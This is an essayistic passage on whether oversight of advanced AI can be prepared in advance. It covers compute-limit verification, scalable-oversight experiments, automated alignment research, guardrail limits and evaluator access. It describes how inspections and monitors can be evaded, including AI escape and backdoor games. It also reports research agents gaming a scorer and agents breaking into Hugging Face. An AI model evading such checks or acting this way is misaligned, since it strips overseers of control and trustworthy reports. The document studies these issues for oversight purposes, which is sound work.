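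Cuts in emissions also add up. If nine of ten equally large polluters stop, they prevent about nine tenths of the warming that the ten would have caused. But inspecting nine of ten AI developers may not protect anyone from an uncontrollable system that the tenth builds.

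## Can oversight of more capable systems be built in advance?

Inspectors with access to all ten developers would still need methods that work on whatever the developers had built. People who want the official to train auditors usually assume that money and research can supply such methods, which would make the obstacle a soft constraint. Many advocates of restraint suspect it is a hard constraint. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 varies by type of oversight. It also suggests a third possibility, that time and money would remove an obstacle, but more slowly than AI changes.

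### Checking a limit on training

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations, the elementary calculations a chip performs, to train one model. Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. They can track random samples of chips from factory to scrapyard. They can also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. Governments could begin such visits immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Chips could also report their own location, but that would require new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one.

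The developer then declares what its chips did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives a formula that cloud companies could apply to each customer, using their logs and billing records:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. If 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the limit allows. A developer who reported 30 per cent would appear to have performed only 0.78 × 10²⁶, and an inspector who had only counted the chips couldn't detect the false figure.

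So inspectors also need evidence that is harder to fake, such as the reruns and power meters in the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe. Power readings may also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls regularly. The cards' power controllers also cause regular fluctuations, but not in step with each other. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) therefore predicts that the controllers' combined signal grows only with the square root of the number of cards, while the training signal grows in proportion to the number of cards. With 10,000 cards, the controllers' signal would be 100 times as strong as with one card, and the training signal 10,000 times as strong.

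A developer could hide the rhythm with a battery that charges and discharges at the right moments, though a meter on the battery would pick up the same rhythm. Finding such a battery wouldn't prove that the developer was hiding anything, because data centres may install them to protect the electricity grid. The larger weakness is that the researchers tested their method only on synthetic data generated from a model of a data centre, so it still has to be tried on a real one.

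Inspectors could learn more from the data passing between chips, but that data may reveal the developer's most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, thinks an ideal scheme would show that a party is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking. The device is so far a schematic design, and it wouldn't help find undeclared data centres.

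Hidden data centres matter because a cheat can choose the method least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to establish four things: the declared jobs really took place, those jobs followed the rules, the declared data centres did nothing else, and there are no undeclared data centres. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time. A sensible cheat would build the hidden data centre, so the scheme would catch them only about 30 per cent of the time, however good the power meters are. Satellite images help, but they could miss a data centre that is underground or underwater.

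People who work on the project may be the best source of information about violations. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 95 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be about 18 per cent. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore keep the team small and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the work, which would leave fewer people to report violations.

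### How soon inspectors could use these methods

Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. Sensors and network taps could be added to existing chips, but researchers would first have to solve several technical problems, and somebody might then have to make and install millions of devices. Security features inside the chips would reveal the most but are the hardest to rely on. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. If the features turned out to be flawed, governments might have to replace the chips, which would cost 120 billion dollars for 4 million chips at 30,000 dollars each.

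Some of this technology is already in use. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chip features meant to let one party test another's model without seeing its secrets. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of these features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly calls hardware methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Even if the official knows which methods will be ready first, she can't decide whether it is safe to wait until she knows how many years the others need.

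There are many proposals for overseeing AI, but few people have built anything. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements and finds up to a hundred measures in a single source. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list had received little or no work by early 2025. In 2024, funders granted 4.1 million dollars for research on one family of monitoring devices, and expected to give another 2 to 10 million for related hardware. Because so few people have worked on these problems, the lack of solutions is weak evidence that they can't be solved. IFP wants government and industry to set up shared test hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre.

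Even a working scheme would become less effective over time. Chips get faster and more numerous, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so a violation that takes a vast data centre today may later fit into a small one. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can prevent violations indefinitely, but think verification can give people time to prepare defences. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries. As computing power grows, a secret project takes less time to reach the level where the others stopped, leaving less time to respond. If both countries do matching safety research and can verify it, cooperation in the model lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but cheaper monitoring would also help under many other assumptions.

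Governments could make a limit last longer by also restricting research into better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people are likely to have the skills for it, so inspectors would have relatively few people to watch. That advantage may not last either, because AI is likely to automate much of this research, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges.

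The obstacles to verifying very large training runs seem surmountable. Verification can start with human inspectors and cameras while engineers work on the sensors. The main danger is that the sensors will be ready only after training runs have become small enough to hide.

### Judging a more capable system

Overseeing a finished model is harder than checking how much computing went into it, because somebody has to judge its work. In one method, called debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope the judge can recognise a mistake once somebody points it out, even if the judge couldn't have found it alone. For example, a doctor might be unable to check an AI system's diagnosis but still see that it ignores a blood test if another system points out the test.

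Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how debate and three other forms of oversight fare as the gap in ability grows. In their debates, two AI systems argued for three rounds and a third chose the winner from the transcript. The other three forms were games in which one AI system tried to outwit an overseer, also an AI system. They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess players use. If the overseer has a score of G and its opponent a score of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

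1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. But a general lead of 400 points doesn't give a system the same lead in every game, so the researchers gave each model separate scores for its general ability and for each role in each game. They fitted lines relating the general scores to the role scores, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system with a general lead of 400 points.

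| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate is hardly better than guessing, although it looks much better than the other games, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50 per cent of the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges chose better on some sets of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In the code game, greater capability helped attackers more than overseers, because more capable attackers more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, not because they hid it better.

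The figures already take into account that the overseer can work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing and a failure is permanent, the chance that people are still in control drops below half after seven stages (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Smaller steps make each check easier but give people more chances to fail. In games that favoured the attacker, Engels and colleagues found that a single step was often best.

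These results are a poor guide to actual failure rates. The researchers told the models to deceive, whereas a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person, and a pretend escape from a company is much easier than a real one. Two real debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are well behind today's models. The newer experiment by Elasky and colleagues suggests that debate can help, though not reliably, when the gap is moderate.

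The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker overseer checking a much stronger system, and training better judges may help. But money doesn't buy progress here as predictably as it buys sensors, because nobody knows which method would close a large gap in capability. Investment looks able to ease the constraint when the gap is moderate, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it can when the gap is very large.

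### Getting AI to do the research

If AI systems can do oversight research themselves, years of work might take only weeks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) attempted one part of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten ways a model can fail to behave as people want, such as flattering users, lying under pressure or making claims its sources don't support. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce each failure in small models.

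Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and saw its score on three to five tests. The researchers combined the scores so that a method scored zero unless it improved on every test, and they rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

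For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid each person $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without being able to test and revise them, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so if scores vary by chance, it is probably partly luck. The 28 people may not have been the field's strongest researchers. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

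They also tried something closer to the official's problem by having a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker system can help correct a stronger one when the gap is small and people have good tests for the faults.

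The agents need those tests, but no tests exist for some faults. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much of the research needed to make AI safe depends on judgements that are hard to check. Even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research, its conclusions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Those errors would give people false assurance, whereas they would at least know if the research had failed.

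Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. None of the methods reported as the best for a failure came from cheating, but these agents didn't do much to avoid detection. AI can therefore already ease the shortage of researcher time for faults people know how to measure. Faster research doesn't show that people can measure other faults, so the official might get more from training people to design tests than to search for fixes.

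### When the tests become too easy

A test that worked well on earlier systems can also stop giving reliable measurements of later ones. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives AI agents the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a person needs. The "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is one half. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

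A likely reason is the shortage of long tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, known as its horizon, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the agent. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, but only to 31. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long.

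Errors in the human completion times make this worse. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might cut the 50 per cent horizons of the most capable models by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

METR can write longer tasks, so nothing here looks like a hard constraint. But it usually pays people to attempt them, and if five experts each spend 100 hours on one task, adding that task takes 500 hours of skilled work. Running an evaluation takes at least another week or two. As agents improve, METR has to keep adding longer tasks just to measure as well as it did before, much as the ministry had to keep training auditors to replace skills that went out of date. OpenAI's September 2026 report of reduced monitorability suggests that overseers can also lose some of their ability to see what a model is doing.

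Even from a reliable horizon, the official would learn little about whether a system is safe for her patients. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. She would have to pay for a different test to find out whether a system gives safe medical advice, and that test, too, would have to be made harder as systems improved.

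### A proof about perfect filters

Nobody has proved that any of these obstacles is a hard constraint, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that some kinds of checking can't be perfect. It considers a chatbot that can produce any finite text and a rule that forbids some texts and permits the rest. A guard is a program that either blocks each text or lets it through. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden text and no permitted one.

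They prove that a perfect guard exists if and only if the rule is "decidable", meaning some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks the rule. Any such algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, because the chatbot can produce any text, a perfect guard has to be right about every text, so it is itself such an algorithm.

When a rule is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only a finite number, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections, which is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

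A guard can enforce a ban on a list of phrases by looking for them, but it can't always tell whether a program would ever delete a hospital's files. Imagine a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation finishes. To judge it, the guard would have to know whether the calculation ever finishes, and no algorithm, however well engineered, can answer that question for every calculation. This is the halting problem, a classic result in computer science.

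Amer and colleagues make clear that the theorem leaves a lot open. Real chatbots stop at some maximum length, so they can produce only a finite number of texts. For any such limit, a perfect guard exists in principle, although there may be no general method for building it. The theorem also counts a guard's mistakes but doesn't measure how often people will encounter them, and infinitely many texts can fool a guard even if ordinary users almost never produce one.

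Attackers deliberately look for forbidden texts that the guard misses. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who gets a forbidden text past the guard 20 per cent of the time and causes 5,000 units of harm each time. The average loss is then at least 1 unit per use (0.001 × 0.2 × 5,000), however accurate the guard is with everyone else. This minimum depends on the attackers' skill and the harm they can do, and people have to measure both.

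Sometimes people can avoid having to predict what a program will do by using a monitor that checks each action before it happens and can stop it. If the program tries to delete a hospital's files, the monitor can block the deletion. This can enforce a ban perfectly if people can list the harmful actions in advance and the monitor checks every action. It doesn't work when the harm depends on what a text means, because sending a patient a message is the same action whether the dose in the message is right or wrong.

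The official's filter is a guard of this kind. Nobody would expect it to enforce a ban on false medical advice without mistakes, though Amer and colleagues don't prove that such a ban is undecidable. The official valued the filter anyway, because it had a 90 per cent chance of averting the harm. If the lack of a perfect check were a good reason not to train auditors, it would be an equally good reason not to buy the filter.

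So some rules can't be enforced perfectly, but she can't tell from this whether her estimate of a 30 per cent chance that the auditors' methods will work is too high or too low. The limit does affect what she may ask of the auditors. Amer and colleagues recommend specifying an error rate for a given kind of use and a given kind of attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce some harmful output. Auditors can test a claim like that and report that a system fails it. If the ministry instead asks them to certify that a chatbot will never give dangerous advice, they can only refuse or mislead the public.

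## Does capacity built early get used?

Even if the auditors' methods work, somebody has to use them, and the official was guessing when she put the chance of that at 40 per cent. If her successors are likely to ignore the auditors, she has less reason to take the filter away from her patients.

She might object that a successor who ignored them would be at fault, and that his likely failing shouldn't reduce what she owes. He does seem to be the one to blame, but the patients would still have lost their filter, and the people she hoped to protect would have gained nothing. So she has to predict what her successors will do, and the best evidence is what happened when other people prepared early.

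### Listening for nuclear tests

Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban, as Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. Underground tests were the hardest, because a buried explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. The experts had records of only one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion the year before, but still concluded that a workable control system was feasible.

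They also estimated that each year it would leave people unable to tell 20 to 100 earthquakes on land from deep explosions of about five kilotons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, published that December. Inspectors would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles for each suspicious event.

*Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explained a couple of years later that the United States would sign a nuclear test ban only if it came with an effective control system. The government therefore had a reason to pay for better seismology. In the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, a panel of seismologists proposed ways to improve the Geneva system without adding staffed posts. Its recommendations led to a large research programme called Vela Uniform. *Seismology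 in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification* credits defence agencies working on Vela with providing the technical basis for all later American test-ban negotiations.

In March 1962, American and British officials agreed that Western instruments could detect events in the Soviet Union down to about magnitude 4.75, or some 125 shallow events a year, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). The Geneva system would reach magnitude 3.75, where ground motion is a tenth as large, but nobody could have it running much before 1965. It would detect about 1,000 shallow events a year, and somebody would have to decide which of them were explosions. An AI monitor that raises eight times as many alarms creates the same problem for the people who investigate them.

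In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they thought seismologists couldn't monitor them well enough, and carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next 30 years. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the 1963 negotiators had wanted. They had learned some of this from the tests themselves.

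The next body to work on the problem, the Group of Scientific Experts, had no treaty to serve. The Conference on Disarmament (1991), the main forum for arms-control talks, dates its creation of the group to a decision of 22 July 1976. Sweden had proposed the group, and most of its members were seismologists. They spent two decades designing and testing an international monitoring network. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes plans for the group's third trial, a realistic test of how quickly countries could collect and share data. The trial began full operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal, 1996).

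By then governments wanted a treaty. The UN General Assembly had voted unanimously in November 1993 for negotiations on a complete ban, but the talks ended in August 1996 without the consensus that the conference's rules required (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

The treaty still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, haven't. The network is already working, though, and it detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The first was probably smaller than one kiloton, well below the five kilotons that had troubled the experts in 1958. Tsunami warning centres also use the network's data. But detection didn't stop North Korea from testing, and no country can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until the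 treaty enters into force.

### Did the seismologists help bring the treaty about?

The argument that capacity built early gets used is that governments had made good monitoring a condition of a ban, and then used the monitoring. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the negotiators were to take the Group of Scientific Experts' work into account. Ringdal writes that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies planned for the treaty, largely because of the group.

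The dates make this look less impressive. If poor monitoring had been the main obstacle, we would expect governments to have banned underground tests around 1970, but they waited another quarter of a century. A government that wants to keep testing can always object that monitoring isn't good enough. *Seismograph diplomacy*, a historian's account, finds that by 1959 political aims were influencing both the American and the Soviet experts' scientific arguments.

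Corden (2013) attributes the national moratoriums on testing to two political causes, neither of which has much to do with seismographs. In his account, governments relied less on nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and they were committed, though incompletely, to limiting the spread of these weapons.

The seismologists made a treaty harder to refuse on technical grounds and quicker to write, though they probably didn't make governments want one. Less than three years passed between the General Assembly's vote in 1993 and the finished text. A group starting in 1993 could hardly have done 17 years of research and trials in that time. This is a judgement about what seems likely, since we can't observe how the negotiations would have gone without the group.

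The long wait matters to the official as much as the eventual success. Someone who joined the group in 1976 at 45 would have been 62 when the General Assembly called for negotiations. Seismologists could wait because they could study earthquakes in the meantime, and because an explosion in 1995 shook the ground the same way as one in 1976. AI auditors might not have other work to do while they wait, and their methods might not apply to later AI systems.

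### A score for pandemic preparedness

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared, scored countries on how well prepared they were for disease outbreaks. It covered prevention, detection, response, health care, compliance with international norms, and general vulnerability. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19.

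Other researchers soon tested the index against the pandemic by calculating the correlation, r, between countries' scores and their deaths. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and it should be negative if preparation saves lives. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found an r of 0.31 between index scores and deaths per million people up to July 2020. A second index of preparedness did no better, with an r of 0.37. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached the conclusion in its title for the rich countries of the OECD. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published attempts to check the index found that it failed its first real test.

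*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) repeated the comparison for major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, and found that the correlation reversed over time. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (r = −0.55). The July 2021 correlation accounts for a substantial share, about 30 per cent, of the variation in deaths between these countries.

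*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers 2020 to 2024, is less encouraging. Countries with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in 2020 and 2021, but there was little sign of this from 2022 onwards. Comparing rich countries only with other rich countries, and emerging economies with one another, weakened the relationship further, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant, so the index may partly have measured wealth.

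These correlations don't show what preparation did for any one country. Suppose that without preparation, an older country would lose 300 people per 100,000 to the virus and a younger one would lose 100. If the older country prepares and prevents a third of its deaths, it still loses 200 per 100,000, twice as many as the unprepared younger country. Comparing only their death rates would make preparation look harmful. Countries also counted deaths differently, and the virus reached some earlier than others.

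The index is still a warning for the official. It scored what countries had, but a laboratory network or an emergency plan does little good if a government delays using it. A poor result can mean that the plan was bad or that nobody followed it, and a correlation between scores and deaths doesn't show which. The official estimated separately how likely her auditors' methods were to work and how likely anyone was to use them. Her ministry won't be measuring either of these if it reports its progress by counting trained auditors.

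### Government testers who had to ask

AI evaluation has a much shorter history. The British government launched what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, after putting an initial 100 million pounds into the taskforce it grew out of. Leading AI companies had agreed to let the institute test their models, but no law required them to.

The companies kept their promise unevenly. Haven (2024) reports in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after their launch, but it was unclear whether it had given the institute access to any beforehand. In April 2024, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do.

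Still, people used this capacity quickly. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet around its release in June 2024 and passed the results to the American institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI named both institutes among its outside testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), and said that third-party assessors had received early versions of its o3 model.

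The British institute was at work within months because it had new models to test from the start, while the seismologists waited decades for a treaty. Developers have fixed problems that the institute found in their models. These fixes suggest that a company will often act on a finding when the repair is fairly cheap. They are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if the institute advised it to abandon its most profitable model.

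Staffing is another weak point. Haven notes that leading researchers at private companies could earn nearly a million dollars a year, far more than the American institute could offer. The official therefore has good reason to worry that AI companies will hire away her auditors.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR started out measuring what AI systems could do. In December 2023 it was offering rewards for difficult tasks to test AI agents on, according to its *Updates*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, somebody outside OpenAI needed to find out what a large group of agents had done and why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated and published their report on 26 August.

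Nobody had trained METR's staff for this particular event, but this use of their skills wasn't completely unforeseen. In January 2025 METR had argued that testing just before release isn't enough, because models can be dangerous inside a company before the public uses them. Its staff also had experience reading agents' records and negotiating with companies over access. People who started learning these things in July could hardly have published a report in August.

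The investigation also had serious limits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six. They had too much material to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said afterwards that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also admitted that researchers lack good ways of understanding what many AI agents working together are doing.

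The official should expect roughly this if she trains her auditors on today's systems. Their general skills may carry over to a new kind of failure, but their methods may not keep up with it. Still, without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

The investigators couldn't order OpenAI to do anything. METR's president gave written evidence on the incident to the US Senate in September, and senators can change the law. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. METR's staff had to ask for records, but a court can compel a company to produce them.

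Money helped make the investigation possible. METR raised commitments of about 71 million dollars in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Featured Research* says that the organisation takes no payment for such assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It can therefore criticise a company without losing a fee, but it could still lose its access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

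In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators ready to start were mostly small groups that had existed for several years, including METR and Apollo Research. If these groups hadn't already existed, both companies could have made their promises knowing that few people could accept the offer.

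The negotiations were hard. OpenAI soon published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before anyone reported them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

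Anthropic then became more open. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly dispute these without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

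A company can also honour such a pledge in a way that weakens it. Anthropic, for example, named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will itself pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a business group together. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

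In October, before its programme began, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said his former colleagues had become afraid to speak up, and evaluators learn much less from frightened staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

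OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of one type of training, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults.

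Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the access limits the magazine describes come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. OpenAI replied that there are no common standards, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

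The terms do protect some of Apollo's independence. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right both to welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and to say that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

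METR's work at Anthropic shows what good access can produce. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed little risk by speeding up AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. For a much more extensive assessment from August to October, which Anthropic treats as separate from its September pledge, METR's researchers saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at about twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Employees had guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence, and the public needs an outsider to make that kind of judgement.

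But readers have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. Advocates of restraint can hardly dismiss that reason, since they worry that oversight research speeds up AI, though it also suits Anthropic to keep such information from its rivals.

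In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Later in November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. METR's findings may have been part of the reason, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the timing is only weak evidence that they were.

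### How much three cases can prove

The official can't judge from three cases how often early preparation proves useful. People remember the seismologists because governments eventually wanted them. People are less likely to write about a laboratory that closed after ten years without a customer, so well-known examples probably make preparation look more successful than it is.

Even three cases drawn at random would tell her little about how often people use such capacity. If she started with no idea of the rate and counted two of the three as used, she could be 90 per cent confident only that the true rate was between about 25 and 90 per cent. That range includes both her guess of 40 per cent and rates low enough to make the filter the better choice.

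It is also unclear what counts as use. The seismic network detects tests, but the treaty it was built for isn't in force. Britain and the United States must have used some of their pandemic preparations against COVID-19, though perhaps late or badly. METR investigated a break-in but had no say in what OpenAI did about it. People can call all of these successes or failures, depending on whether they want to fund preparation.

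### What made use more likely

The cases are better evidence of how capacity gets used than of how often. The first requirement is access. Western seismologists could detect Soviet tests without Soviet permission because tremors from an explosion travel through the ground across borders. AI evaluators mostly need a company's permission. Where access depends on goodwill, a company can narrow it from "employee level" to a list of approved colleagues in two months. A legal right of access would be harder to withdraw.

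Funding has to last through the years when nobody seems to need the work. American defence agencies paid for seismology long before there was a complete test ban to verify, and the Group of Scientific Experts kept meeting for two decades. AI evaluators depend on donors, on governments whose priorities may change, or on the companies they assess. METR's $71 million is a large sum for a small non-profit, but it came during intense public worry about AI, and donors may lose interest.

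Someone must also be able to act on the findings. The seismologists had negotiators whose mandate required them to consider the group's work. METR can inform a company, a senator or the public, none of whom has to act. The official could press for a law requiring the minister to respond publicly to the auditors' reports within, say, 60 days. The minister could still make a bad decision, but couldn't quietly ignore the reports.

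These conditions make it more likely that capacity will be used, but they don't guarantee it. The United States had money, laboratories and officials with legal powers when COVID-19 arrived, but it fared badly despite its high score.

In the cases where early preparation was used, the people who had prepared had also kept practising. Seismologists ran trial networks before there was a treaty, and the British institute and METR were testing models long before July 2026. That is another reason for the official to start any auditors she trains on this year's medical chatbots, and to have them report to the minister every few months. Her successor would then inherit a team that the companies and the minister were used to hearing from.
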